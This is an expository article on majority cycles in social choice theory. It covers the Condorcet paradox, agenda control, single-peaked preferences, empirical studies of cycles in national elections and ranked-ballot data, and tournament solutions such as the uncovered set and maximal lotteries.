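# Majority cycles, agenda control and the instability of collective choice

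## Pairwise majority voting and the Condorcet paradox

Social choice theory studies how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions, and much of it concerns a problem with majority voting. When a group has three or more options, most members may prefer A to B, most may prefer B to C, and most may prefer C to A. This is called the Condorcet paradox, or the paradox of voting, after the Marquis de Condorcet, the French mathematician and philosopher who published it in 1785. Whichever of the three the group chooses, there is another that most members prefer. The outcome then depends partly on things other than the members' preferences, such as who draws up the list of options and the order in which the group votes on them.

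Majority cycles cannot occur with only two options. In 1952 Kenneth May proved that simple majority rule is the only procedure for choosing between two options that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, gives a result for any combination of preferences, and responds in the right direction when voters change their minds. McLean (2019), in *Precursors to Public Choice*, counts May's proof among the results that began modern social choice theory. A natural way to extend majority rule to more than two options is to take a majority vote on each pair.

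A *profile* is the list of every voter's ranking of the options. Each ranking is *transitive*, meaning that if a voter ranks x above y and y above z, that voter must also rank x above z. The *majority relation* records which option wins each vote between two options, assuming for now that people vote for the option they prefer. An option that beats every other option in these pairwise votes is a *Condorcet winner*. There can be at most one, since two Condorcet winners would each have to beat the other.

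A Condorcet winner need not be many people's favorite. In an example of Condorcet's that the Mathematical Association of America has published in translation, 60 voters choose among three candidates. A has 23 first-place votes, B has 19 and C has 18. Yet C beats A by 37 to 23 and B by 41 to 19, because all of A's and B's supporters rank C second. An election that counts only first choices would elect A.

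### A cycle with three voters

Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner. The smallest example, which opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), has three voters and three options. Voter 1 ranks the options A ≻ B ≻ C, voter 2 ranks them B ≻ C ≻ A, and voter 3 ranks them C ≻ A ≻ B, where ≻ means "is preferred to".

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so A beats B by two votes to one. Voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, so B beats C. Voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so C beats A by two to one, even though a person with consistent preferences who ranked A above B and B above C would also rank A above C. The majority relation contains a loop, or *majority cycle*, and every option loses to another.

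Each voter's preferences are transitive, but a different pair of voters forms the majority in each vote. Transitivity requires a voter who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C, and only voter 1 holds both of those preferences. In an electorate of any size, the majorities for A over B and for B over C share at least one voter, but the overlap can be small, and voters outside it need not prefer A to C.

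Condorcet's first example of a cycle was larger, with 60 voters. Barnett's *The French Connection* gives the passage in English. A beats B by 33 to 27, B beats C by 42 to 18, and C beats A by 35 to 25. Only 23 voters belong to both of the first two majorities, fewer than the 31 needed for A to beat C. The first-place votes are 23 for A, 19 for B and 18 for C, the same as in the example where C was the Condorcet winner. Condorcet changed only the second and third places. So first choices alone don't show whether an electorate has a pairwise winner or a cycle.

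He also counted the possible majority relations. Three options make three pairs, and either side can win each pair, so there are eight possible relations without ties. Six are rankings and two are cycles. With four options there are 64 possible relations but only 24 rankings, and with five there are 1,024 and 120. The number of relations that aren't rankings therefore grows quickly as options are added, but these counts don't show how likely a cycle is, because that depends on how real preferences are distributed.

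A cycle matters in practice because voting has to stop at some point. Suppose B is the *status quo*, the option that stays in force if no proposal passes. One member proposes A, which beats B. Another proposes C, which beats A. A third proposes returning to B, which beats C. After three votes, each decided by a majority, the group is back to the policy it started with.

Most bodies limit the voting with an *agenda*, which sets the options put to a vote and the order in which they are voted on. If the three voters first choose between A and B and then set the winner against C, C wins. If they start with B and C and then bring in A, A wins. If they leave B until last, B wins. Dropping an option can also change the winner. C wins without B, A wins without C, and B wins without A. A Condorcet winner, however, still wins if any of the other options are deleted. Grofman uses this fact in a short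 proof in *Some notes on voting schemes and the will of the majority*.

### Four options

A slightly bigger profile will be useful later. There are again three voters, now with four options:

- Voter 1: c ≻ d ≻ a ≻ b
- Voter 2: b ≻ c ≻ d ≻ a
- Voter 3: a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d

Going through the six pairs gives the majority relation.

| Pair | Voters who prefer the first | Voters who prefer the second | Result |
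|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 1, 3 | 2 | a beats b |
| b and c | 2, 3 | 1 | b beats c |
| b and d | 2, 3 | 1 | b beats d |
| c and a | 1, 2 | 3 | c beats a |
| c and d | 1, 2, 3 | none | c beats d |
| d and a | 1, 2 | 3 | d beats a |

Every option loses at least once, so there is no Condorcet winner, and one cycle runs through all four: a beats b, b beats c, c beats d, and d beats a. Only the vote between c and d is unanimous. An option is *Pareto-dominated* when there is another available option that every voter prefers to it, so c dominates d. All three rankings place d directly after c, so d can be thought of as a version of c with a small defect that everybody dislikes.

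Majority voting can lead a group from c to d even though every member prefers c to d. A majority prefers b to c, a majority prefers a to b, and a majority prefers d to a, so a group that starts at c can reach d in three majority votes.

### When the options lie on a line

Both profiles above are contrived, but disagreements in politics could produce one. *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, the 1950 paper in which the economist Kenneth Arrow announced his impossibility theorem, pointed to recent bills in the US Congress on federal aid to schools. The choices were no aid, aid to public schools only, and aid to both public and parochial (church-run) schools. Arrow didn't say how each group ranked them, but it is easy to imagine three blocs of similar size. One wants to spend as little as possible. Another wants aid for public schools only, but prefers aid for both to no aid. The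 third wants aid for both, but prefers no aid to aid for public schools only. The result is a cycle: no aid beats aid for public schools only, which beats aid for both, which beats no aid.

If the options are ordered by cost, the last bloc prefers both the cheapest and the most expensive options to the middle one. The Scottish economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that without preferences of this kind the cycle disappears.

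Black's condition is that preferences be *single-peaked*. The options can be arranged along one line, the same for every voter, so that each voter has a favorite position, or *ideal point*, and likes options less and less as they move away from it on either side. Voters must agree on the line, but they may disagree about where the best point is. The condition does not determine how a voter compares an option to the left of the ideal point with one to the right of it. The assumption is most natural for numerical questions such as the legal school-leaving age, which Vlek (2009) mentions in *Duncan Black* as one of Black's cases.

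Under this condition, the median voter's ideal point beats every other option when the number of voters is odd. This result is called the *median voter theorem*, and its proof is mostly counting.

1. Line up the n voters by ideal point and let m be the ideal point of the voter in the middle. At least (n + 1)/2 voters, a majority, have ideal points at m or to its right. At least (n + 1)/2 have ideal points at m or to its left.
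2. Take any option y to the left of m. For everyone whose ideal point is at m or to its right, going from y to m is a move toward the ideal point that doesn't overshoot it. All of them prefer m to y, and they are a majority.
3. If y is to the right of m, the same argument applies to the voters whose ideal points are at m or to its left.

So m is the Condorcet winner, provided it is among the options. If five committee members favor school-leaving ages of 14, 15, 16, 17 and 18, then 16 beats any other age. The members who favor 16, 17 and 18 vote for it over 15, and those who favor 14, 15 and 16 vote for it over 17. How strongly members feel doesn't affect the result. If the member who favors 18 switched to 21, the median would still be 16.

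Black's condition guarantees a winner, and it also makes the whole majority relation transitive when the number of voters is odd and no voter is indifferent between two options. Preferences over any three options are still single-peaked, so one of the three beats the other two, and they can't form a cycle. Because no pairwise vote can tie, any longer cycle would have to contain a cycle of three, so longer cycles are impossible too. With an even number of voters, the two middle ideal points can tie, and Black had the committee's chair break the tie.

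Preferences over three options are single-peaked exactly when some option is ranked last by nobody, since that option can go in the middle of the line. In the three-voter cycle, voter 1 ranks C last, voter 2 ranks A last and voter 3 ranks B last, so no option can go in the middle. Preferences that aren't single-peaked don't always produce a cycle, though. If more than half of the voters share one ranking, the majority relation matches that ranking, whatever the other voters prefer.

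A Roman Senate vote from around 105 CE illustrates the role of the median. After Afranius Dexter was found dead, the Senate had to decide whether to acquit, banish or execute his freedmen. Pliny the Younger led the senators who wanted acquittal, the largest group but not a majority. He got the Senate to vote on all three options at once so that the largest group would win. The leader of those who wanted execution then moved with his followers to support banishment, which won. McLean notes that banishment was the Condorcet winner if preferences were single-peaked from lenient to severe, which is a reasonable guess.

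Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) point out in *Aggregation and Social Choice* that the theorem does not extend to elections in which candidates differ in more than one dimension.

### From Condorcet to Arrow

People have discovered these results several times. McLean begins the story with Pliny and credits Ramon Llull, a medieval scholar concerned with church elections, with first bringing algebra to the subject. Condorcet went much further. He continued to support pairwise voting despite cycles, which he took as a sign that the voters' opinions were uncertain, and he spent several pages on a procedure for choosing a winner when they occurred. Few readers could follow it. Barnett quotes Isaac Todhunter, a nineteenth-century mathematician, who found the work's "obscurity and self-contradiction" "without any parallel". In 1873 Charles Dodgson, the Oxford mathematician better known as Lewis Carroll,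 started from scratch, unaware of Condorcet's work on voting.

Black did the same in the 1940s. He failed to get an early version of his theory published in 1947, and some of its chapters came out as articles instead. Black (1987), in *The Theory of Committees and Elections*, recalled that when he first tried to publish he "did not even know that it had a history". He saw that the median result had limits. When preferences are not single-peaked, there may be no majority winner, and in his 1948 article he called this "by no means exceptional". Arrow was working on the same problems, and in 1950 he described the paradox of voting as "well-known". A dispute followed over which of the two had priority, and a historian quoted by Igersheim in *Duncan Black and group decision-making* calls it "bitter and unresolved".

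Arrow proved that this kind of problem is not confined to majority rule. With three or more options, no method of combining rankings can do all of the following: accept any rankings the voters might have, always return a consistent group ranking, respect unanimous preferences, compare each pair of options using only the voters' preferences between those two, and avoid making one voter a dictator. Pairwise majority voting fails because it can produce cycles, and a method that never produces a cycle must fail in some other way. Single-peaked preferences avoid the problem because the theorem applies only when voters may hold any ranking.

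## How often majority cycles occur

Calculating the probability of a majority cycle requires an assumption about which rankings voters hold. Condorcet's count of the possible majority relations does not give this probability, because some relations are more likely than others. The oldest assumption still in wide use is *impartial culture*, which Guilbaud proposed in 1952. Under it, each voter is equally likely to hold any possible ranking, independently of all the others.

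### Voters who rank at random

Three options can be ranked in six ways, so three voters can form 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles, all equally likely under impartial culture. A cycle requires the voters to have three different favorites, since an option that two of them rank first beats both others. It also requires three different last choices, since an option that two of them rank last loses to both others. There are six ways to assign the favorites and, for each, two ways to assign the last choices. A cycle therefore occurs in 6 × 2 = 12 of the 216 profiles, or 5.6%.

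With more voters the figure rises a little. In a very large electorate each pairwise vote is a coin toss, but A's votes against B and C are linked, because a voter who prefers A to B has a two-in-three chance of preferring A to C as well. The correlation is 1/3, and a normal approximation gives the probability that A wins both votes:

1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/2π ≈ 0.304

The probability that one of the three options is a Condorcet winner is 0.912, which leaves an 8.8% chance of a cycle. With 101 voters, the chance of a cycle is already 8.7%.

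The number of options matters much more. In simulations with 25 voters, the share of profiles without a Condorcet winner rises from 8.4% with three options to 24.2% with five and 47.5% with ten. *On the probability of a Condorcet winner* (Sauermann, 2022) shows that for any fixed odd number of voters from three up, the chance of a Condorcet winner falls to zero as options are added. With three voters and n options, it is close to 2.78/√n when n is large, or less than 3% for 10,000 options. The chance of a cycle anywhere among the options is higher than the chance of having no Condorcet winner, since some cycles leave a Condorcet winner in place. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, in a random model of how people rank AI responses, the chance of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially as responses are added.

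These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that the electorate has no leaning. Suppose that each of a million voters has a 51% chance of preferring A to B, instead of 50%. A's expected margin is then 20,000 votes, while the typical random swing in that margin is about 1,000, so A is practically certain to win. Caizergues, Durand and colleagues (2025) discuss a standard way of modeling such a leaning, the Mallows model, in *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates*. In this model, a ranking is less likely the more swaps of neighboring options it takes to turn it into a fixed reference ranking. However weak the pull toward the reference ranking, the probability that its top option is the Condorcet winner tends to 1 as the electorate grows. Impartial culture is the special case in which the pull is zero.

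Sauermann showed that cycles can be more likely than under impartial culture, which William Gehrlein, author of the standard book on these probabilities, had argued was the worst case. If voters hold only the rankings A ≻ B ≻ C, B ≻ C ≻ A and C ≻ A ≻ B, each with probability one third, three voters produce a cycle 22% of the time, and a large electorate almost always does. An earlier theorem shows that for three options impartial culture is the worst case if the majority preferences of the population from which voters are drawn don't form a cycle. So the model overstates cycling only if real populations meet that condition, which has to be checked against data.

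### Cycles in 253 national elections

Most elections record only first choices, which can't reveal a cycle. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) therefore uses data from the Comparative Study of Electoral Systems, an international project that puts the same questions to voters after national elections. Respondents rate up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale from dislike to like. The data cover 253 elections in 59 countries between 1996 and 2021, with 424,413 respondents.

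Barbaro and Kurella turned the ratings into rankings. Someone who gives A a 7, B a 9 and C a 4 ranks them B ≻ A ≻ C. Equal ratings count as indifference, and parties that a respondent did not rate are placed below those they did. One party beats another if more respondents rank it higher than rank it lower, so people who are indifferent between the two are not counted in that comparison.

Among 212 parliamentary elections they found no election without a Condorcet winner. Among 41 presidential elections they found one, Peru in 2011.

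A sample of voters can miss a cycle or produce a spurious one, particularly where margins are thin. Barbaro and Kurella used a bootstrap to test how sensitive their results were to sampling. They drew 10,000 new samples, with replacement, from each election's respondents and repeated the analysis on each. In 198 of the parliamentary elections and 34 of the presidential ones, none of the 10,000 samples contained a cyclical majority. Cycles appeared in a noticeable share of the samples for only two parliamentary elections, Peru in 2011 (about 18%) and Iceland in 2003 (about 11%).

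The Peruvian presidential cycle is fragile, since 73.9% of the unweighted bootstrap samples gave a consistent ranking. Some of the surveys come with weights that correct for underrepresented groups of voters. When Barbaro and Kurella applied them to Peru, the cycle disappeared from all 10,000 samples, and Alejandro Toledo was the Condorcet winner in 96.7% of them. Weighting had the opposite effect in Croatia's 2007 election, where cycles appeared in 11.4% of the weighted samples but not in the original data.

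They also added a random number between −1.1 and 1.1 to every rating, which broke all ties and reversed some close preferences. The share of runs with a cycle fell to 2% for Iceland. Four elections had cycles in more than 5% of these runs, including Peru at 10.7%.

A cycle can also occur among parties that all lose to the Condorcet winner, so Barbaro and Kurella checked every set of three options in every election, 8,099 sets in all. They found five cycles, or 0.06%, whereas the impartial culture model predicts about 700.

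### Why there are so few

Single-peaked preferences rule out cycles, and so does *value restriction*, a broader condition that the economist Amartya Sen published in 1966. It requires that every set of three options include one that no voter ranks first, one that no voter ranks second, or one that no voter ranks last. Real electorates violate both conditions, because in a survey of a thousand people nearly every possible ranking is held by somebody.

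Barbaro and Kurella argue that an approximate version is enough. With one party on the left, one in the center and one on the right, voters should rank the center party last less often than either of the other two. Their surveys fit this pattern.

Some arithmetic shows why this helps. If the parties are L, M and R, with M in the center, and nobody is indifferent, a voter with L ≻ M ≻ R and a voter with R ≻ M ≻ L cancel out in all three pairwise votes. Removing every pair of voters with opposite rankings therefore changes no margin, and it leaves at most three kinds of ranking. These produce a cycle only if they are L ≻ M ≻ R, M ≻ R ≻ L and R ≻ L ≻ M, or the reverse of these three, and fewer than half of the remaining voters hold each one. Both sets include a ranking with M last, so a cycle requires that more voters hold some ranking with M last than hold its exact reverse, which has M first.

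The Dutch election of 2017 was the closest three-way contest that Barbaro and Kurella examined. The centrist party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 respondents to 327, and the VVD beat the Greens by 376 to 368. Reversing both results would have created a cycle. Despite the small margins, the bootstrap did not often do this, because reversing both requires extra voters who rank the Greens first, the VVD second and D66 last, and only 50 of the 938 respondents had that ranking. Extra voters with other rankings help with one reversal at most, and some work against both. D66 was the Condorcet winner in the survey, although it came fourth in the election, with 12% of the vote.

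There is good evidence for the ideological explanation, but voters' preferences do not fit neatly on a single left–right scale. Barbaro and Kurella fitted a statistical model in which people gave lower ratings to parties further from them on that scale. The model accounts for 83% of the variation in ratings, but that includes differences between respondents and between elections. Left–right distance alone accounts for about half. A separate analysis of the ratings found three underlying dimensions in 49% of the elections and two in another 34%. Majorities were consistent in these elections even though voters' preferences were not one-dimensional.

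Popularity is another source of agreement. *Estimating the Probability of a Voting Cycle* (Song 2021) uses 1,022 sets of German survey responses from 1977 to 2019, in which people rated leading politicians from −5 to 5. Among 181,579 sets of three politicians, 206 had a cycle (0.113%, or one in 881), counting those with a tied vote. These observations are far from independent, because the same politicians appear month after month, but the rate is far below the 8.8% expected in a large electorate if every ranking were equally likely. Song also found that when two politicians had different median ratings, the one with the lower median won the pairwise vote in only 213 of 41,512 cases. If most people broadly agree on who is better, ideology isn't needed to prevent a cycle. Song also cites a study of Netflix film ratings in which about one set of three films in 2,000 had a cycle.

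### Other elections

A 2014 review by Van Deemen covered studies of 265 elections, 25 of which (9.4%) had a majority cycle, and concluded that the practical relevance of Condorcet's paradox was "still unsettled". The rate is probably too high, since researchers who find a cycle have more reason to write about it than those who don't.

Barbaro and Kurella found no cycle in 212 parliamentary elections, which is a strong result about the elections in their data set. They regard two national elections in the earlier literature as likely cases of a cycle: Denmark in 1994, which Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard studied, and the United States in 2016, which Richard Potthoff and Michael Munger studied. Their data contradict neither, because the surveys begin in 1996 and, for most US presidential elections, include ratings of only two candidates, which is too few for a cycle.

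Ranked ballots avoid the step from ratings to rankings. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, collected several large sets of them.

| Elections | Number | With a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1998–2024 | 538 | 536 |
| Scottish local councils | 1,070 | 1,056 |
| Australian state and mayoral elections | 328 | 328 |

Two of the 14 Scottish exceptions appear in their results as ties. The American exceptions are a 2021 Minneapolis city council race and a 2022 Oakland school board race. In Minneapolis, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. Voters could rank only three of the five candidates, and McCune (2023) points out in *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* that the cycle might have vanished if they could have ranked all five. He calls Oakland the first documented American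 case in which voters could rank every candidate.

### What counts as a majority

Excluding write-in candidates, the Oakland election had three candidates and 26,432 ballots. Many voters left part of the ballot blank, and McCune treats a voter who ranked only one candidate as indifferent between the other two.

| Result | For the winner | For the loser | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hutchinson beats Resnick | 12,421 | 12,165 | 1,846 |
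| Resnick beats Manigo | 12,352 | 11,753 | 2,327 |
| Manigo beats Hutchinson | 11,370 | 11,322 | 3,740 |

This is a cycle if a candidate needs only more supporters than opponents to beat another. If a win requires a majority of everyone who voted, no candidate beats another, because none in the table has the support of half the voters, which would be 13,216. The margin of 48 votes between Manigo and Hutchinson is also tiny compared with the 3,740 people who ranked only Resnick and might have preferred either of the other two.

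The same choice of definition explains most of an apparent conflict between findings on national elections. In *The Core of the Party System*, Desai and Kalandrakis (2022) analyzed 196 surveys from the project that Barbaro and Kurella used, and often found no Condorcet winner. Desai and Kalandrakis require a Condorcet winner to be strictly preferred to each rival by at least half of all voters, so every indifferent respondent counts against it. In the Dutch example, Barbaro and Kurella count D66 as beating the VVD, but the 342 respondents who preferred D66 are only 36% of all 938, too few to meet the stricter standard.

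Desai and Kalandrakis also looked for *core* parties, meaning parties that no majority would replace with another existing party when indifferent voters count in the party's favor. The published version of their paper, Kalandrakis and Desai (2025), reports at least one core party in every survey, but a Condorcet winner in only 13.8% to 42.3% of them, a range that reflects uncertainty about what the samples can establish. Most of the elections without a Condorcet winner in this sense have several unbeaten parties because large numbers of people rated them equally, so the lack of a winner is not evidence of a cycle.

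Which standard is better depends partly on what an equal rating means. Desai and Kalandrakis suggest that some respondents rate their favorite party carefully and then give many of the rest the same low score. If so, the strict standard misses some real Condorcet winners. But where people really don't mind which of two parties governs, it seems odd to say that a majority prefers one of them. Barbaro and Kurella's wins are then better described as pluralities among those who care.

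Other measurement choices can change the winner. McDonald, Budge and Best (2012), in *Electoral Majorities, Political Parties, and Collective Representation*, found a Condorcet-winning party in each of 12 countries. Desai and Kalandrakis say that McDonald and his colleagues inferred preferences from how likely people said they were to vote for each party, which can differ from how much people like it. The two studies disagree about more than half the countries, although they also use surveys from different years.

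### Committees and legislatures

In all of these elections, voters choose from a short list that parties and candidates have already narrowed. Desai and Kalandrakis illustrate this limitation with five voters and four parties, placed on a plane so that each voter prefers whichever party is nearer. One party beats the other three, but a majority would prefer a platform that no party offers. Voters in an election can't choose that platform, but a legislator can propose it as an amendment. The rarity of cycles among parties is therefore weak evidence that cycles are rare in bodies that can invent new options.

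Small groups choosing from long lists of options fairly often have no Condorcet winner. Todd and Volić examined 22,309 polls from a free internet voting service, and only 73.6% had one. The polls with a winner averaged nine options and 33 ballots, closer to a committee than to a national election. Some of the failures must be ties, which are common when few people vote. Cycles explain many of the rest. Andrew Myers, who runs the service, found cycles in 17% of polls with at least 10 votes, 2.1% of those with at least 100 and 1.2% of those with at least 300, in an earlier set of 10,354 polls.

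Legislatures are harder to study because they rarely vote on every pair of options. A researcher usually has to infer some of the members' preferences from speeches, party positions or other votes, and members may have voted tactically. One of the better-documented cases is the US Senate's 1925 debate over Muscle Shoals, a federal power and nitrate complex in Alabama. John Neufeld, William Hausman and Ronald Rapoport used the roll calls to identify a cycle among plans to lease the complex to private industry, have the government run it, and refer the matter to a commission. Researchers have also analyzed the Norwegian parliament's 1992 vote on a site for Oslo's main airport and Dutch decisions on the Borssele nuclear power station as instances of the paradox. The political scientist William Riker reconstructed several more from the history of Congress, but critics dispute his reconstructions.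 Researchers cannot calculate a rate from such cases, because scholars chose them for looking like cycles and did not count the ordinary bills that passed without one.

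## Choosing a winner when majorities cycle

A group without a Condorcet winner can still rule out some options. Theorists call the rules for doing this *tournament solutions*. A *tournament* is a majority relation without ties, drawn with an arrow from the winner of each pair to the loser. A tournament solution uses only these arrows, not the size of each majority, to choose one or more winners. It must treat the options alike, so that relabeling them changes only the labels in the result. *Tournament Solutions*, by Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein, surveys about a dozen. All those described here choose only the Condorcet winner when there is one.

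Sometimes there has to be more than one winner. In a cycle of three, each option beats one other and loses to one other, so the arrows don't distinguish them and every tournament solution returns all three. Larger tournaments can offer more grounds for choosing between options. David McGarvey proved in 1953 that every possible pattern of arrows comes from some profile.

Several of the rules give different results for the four-option profile introduced earlier. In that profile, a beats b, b beats c and d, c beats a and d, and d beats a.

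### Ruling options out

The *top cycle* is the smallest set of options in which every member beats every option outside it. It must therefore contain every option that beats a member. If it contains b, it must also contain a, which beats b, d, which beats a, and c, which beats d. So the top cycle is all four options, including d, even though every voter prefers c to d.

The *Copeland rule* picks the options with the most pairwise wins. Here b and c have two wins each, while a and d have one each, so the rule picks b and c. Counting wins is perhaps the most obvious way to extend Condorcet's idea. Excluding a is harder to defend than excluding d, though, for reasons that involve copies of options.

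Peter Fishburn in 1977 and Nicholas Miller in 1980 independently proposed a more careful test. One option *covers* another if it beats that option and also beats everything that option beats. The *uncovered set* contains the options that no other option covers. In the profile, d's only win is over a, and c beats d and a, so c covers d. No option covers a, b or c, so those three form the uncovered set.

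This test always removes Pareto-dominated options. If every voter prefers c to d, anyone who prefers d to some third option also prefers c to it, so c beats whatever d beats. Felix Brandt and Christian Geist proved in 2014 that a tournament solution always avoids Pareto-dominated options only if it always chooses from the uncovered set. Equivalently, an option is uncovered exactly when it can reach every other option in at most two majority wins, which is easier to check. Option a is uncovered because it beats b, which beats c and d. Option d is covered because it needs three wins to reach c. When policies are points in a space, researchers also use the uncovered set to predict where majority voting will end up.

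The *Banks set* consists of the top option from each group that contains no cycle and to which no other option can be added without creating one. The profile has three such groups: b, c and d, with b on top; c, d and a, with c on top; and a and b, with a on top. The Banks set is again a, b and c. Jeffrey Banks introduced it in 1985 to describe which outcomes an agenda setter can get from sophisticated voters under the amendment procedure.

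The uncovered set has a weakness that takes five options to show. Suppose P beats Q, R and T; Q beats R and S; R beats S and T; S beats P and T; and T beats only Q. P covers T, so T is eliminated. R survives only because it beats T; otherwise Q would cover it. It seems wrong for R to survive by beating an option that has already been eliminated.

Deleting covered options repeatedly would remove R, but rules of that kind often have a worse defect: an option can lose its place by gaining support. Bhaskar Dutta's *minimal covering set*, from 1988, avoids this. It is the smallest set such that any outside option would be covered if added to the set on its own. It consists of P, Q and S in the five-option example, and of a, b and c in the four-option profile.

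### A lottery that no other lottery beats

Germain Kreweras in 1965 and Fishburn in 1984 suggested looking for a winner among lotteries over the options. *Breaking the Metric Voting Distortion Barrier* (2023) presents the idea as a game between two players, Alice and Bob. Each picks an option, either directly or at random with probabilities they choose. Alice's score can be taken as the number of voters who prefer her option to Bob's minus the number who prefer Bob's to hers. Bob's score is the negative of Alice's, so the game is *zero-sum*.

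If there is a Condorcet winner, Alice should pick it. In a cycle, any option she is known to pick loses to another option, so she does better to randomize. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that the game has a value, which is an average score that Alice can guarantee herself at least, and Bob can hold her to, if each chooses the right probabilities. Since the players have the same choices and opposite scores, neither can have an advantage, and the value is zero. A *maximal lottery* is a set of probabilities that guarantees Alice an average of at least zero.

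In the four-option profile, the maximal lottery assigns a probability of one third to each of a, b and c. The numbers in this table are Alice's scores.

| Bob picks | Alice draws a | Alice draws b | Alice draws c | Alice's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| b | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| c | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| d | −1 | +1 | +3 | +1 |

If Bob randomizes too, Alice's average is a weighted average of the last column, so it can't be negative. *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* (2022) gives the same guarantee in terms of voters. If we pick a voter at random and draw one outcome from the maximal lottery and one from any other lottery, the voter is at least as likely to prefer the first outcome to the second as the second to the first. When the number of voters is odd and no voter is indifferent between any two outcomes, there is exactly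 one maximal lottery.

The size of the majorities can affect the probabilities. In a cycle of three, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. In Oakland's 2022 school board election, Hutchinson beat Resnick by 256 votes, Resnick beat Manigo by 599 and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 48. The maximal lottery would have given Hutchinson about a 66% chance, Manigo 28% and Resnick 5%. Manigo's chance is about five times Resnick's, although Resnick beat Manigo by the largest margin. The probabilities are chosen to balance the game, so they are a poor measure of each candidate's strength.

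Another version of the lottery uses only the arrows and scores every win as 1. In Oakland it would give each candidate a probability of one third. The options with positive probability in this version form the *bipartisan set*.

### How the rules compare

The bipartisan set always lies inside the minimal covering set, which lies inside the uncovered set, which lies inside the top cycle. The Copeland winners and the Banks set also lie inside the uncovered set. The Banks set and the minimal covering set always overlap, but the Copeland winners can all fall outside both. *The Banks Set and the Bipartisan Set May Be Disjoint* (2023) settled the open question of whether those two sets always overlap by constructing a tournament of 36 options in which they do not. Nine of the options are in the bipartisan set and the other 27 are in the Banks set.

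| Rule | Winners in the four-option profile | Can copies of one option change whether others win? | Can removing losers change the winners? | Is there a fast way to compute it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top cycle | a, b, c, d | No | No | Yes |
| Copeland | b, c | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Uncovered set | a, b, c | No | Yes | Yes |
| Banks set | a, b, c | No | Yes | No |
| Minimal covering set | a, b, c | No | No | Yes |
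| Maximal lottery | a, b, c (one third each) | No | No | Yes |

"Fast" here means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of options. Copeland only requires counting wins, and linear programming, a standard optimization method, finds a maximal lottery. Deciding whether a given option is in the Banks set is *NP-complete*, even with five voters. NP-complete problems are a large class for which nobody knows a fast method that always works. Finding one member of the Banks set is easy, though. If we go through the options in any order and keep each one that beats all those kept so far, the last one kept is in the set.

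Patrick Slater's rule of 1961 is also hard to compute. The winner is the top option in the ranking that disagrees with the fewest arrows. In the four-option profile, the ranking b ≻ c ≻ d ≻ a disagrees only with a's win over b, so b wins. For a committee with ten options, a computer can check every possibility, so these difficulties matter only for much longer lists.

### Adding copies and removing losers

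The other two properties in the table matter whenever someone controls the list of options. In the four-option profile, d is a slightly worse copy of c. Without d, a, b and c form a symmetrical cycle, and Copeland returns all three. Adding d gives b and c an extra win each and a another loss, which eliminates a. A supporter of b or c therefore has a reason to propose d, even though every voter prefers c to d.

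The *Borda rule* has the same problem in a stronger form. Jean-Charles de Borda, Condorcet's contemporary, proposed giving each option points according to its place in each voter's ranking, here from three for first place down to zero for last. Without d, the other three options tie. With d, c gets 6 points, b gets 5, a gets 4 and d gets 3, so c wins. Maximal lotteries resist this kind of manipulation. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), which uses them to compare AI models, notes that identical copies share the original option's probability. If a majority prefers one copy to the other, as with c and d, the preferred copy gets all of that probability.

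Removing options that didn't win can also change the result. If the group drops d after Copeland's rule has chosen b and c, then a, b and c all win. If it instead drops both losers, a and d, then b wins alone. Brandt, Geist and Strobel (2016), in *Analyzing the Practical Relevance of Voting Paradoxes*, call this the *agenda contraction paradox* and estimate how often it occurs.

In their main simulations, every possible tally of how many voters hold each ranking is equally likely. With four options and 1,000 voters, the paradox affects the Copeland rule in 9% of elections and the Borda rule in 33%. For *minimax*, which picks the option whose worst pairwise defeat is smallest, the rate approaches 331/2048, or about 16%, as the electorate grows. The paradox is more common in small electorates, and ties make a surprisingly large difference. With six options, the rate for Copeland is 44% with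 50 voters but 26% with 51.

These rates come from a model that produces too many cycles. When a Condorcet winner exists, a rule that always picks it avoids the paradox, because that option remains the Condorcet winner after other options are removed. In simulations where voters and options are points on a plane, the paradox becomes very rare in large electorates under every rule in the study except Borda, where its rate stays above 20%.

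Data from real preferences show a similar pattern. In a library of 314 sets of rankings, the paradox occurred 17 times for Borda, three times for Copeland and once for minimax. Of about 11 million four-film elections derived from Netflix ratings, 54,650 had no Condorcet winner. The paradox affected Copeland in 4,400 of those, minimax in 18,470 and Borda in 54,620. For Copeland and minimax, then, the paradox is a problem for groups already in a cycle, and it is common among them.

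### Why no rule always gives a single stable winner

Ideally, a voting rule would pick one winner and keep that choice when someone adds or removes an irrelevant option. In the three-voter cycle, no rule can do this if it treats all voters and all options alike and decides between two options by majority vote. Such a rule must declare A, B and C tied. If C then drops out, A beats B by two votes to one, so B is no longer among the winners.

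A weaker requirement is that when a newcomer enters, the original winner should still be among the winners if it beats the newcomer head to head. A newcomer that makes such a winner lose is a *spoiler*. Polls suggest that Al Gore would have beaten George W. Bush in Florida in 2000 if Ralph Nader had not been on the ballot. Gore would also have beaten Nader head to head, but he lost with both opponents running.

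Holliday, Norman and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting*, prove that with up to four options, no rule can treat voters alike, treat options alike, prevent spoilers by satisfying the requirement about newcomers, and always return a single winner when all the pairwise margins differ. Requiring the margins to differ excludes the symmetrical cases where a tie is unavoidable, and large electorates nearly always meet this condition. The proof relied on a program that searches for contradictions among logical conditions, and they used the proof checker Lean to verify the translation of the problem into those conditions.

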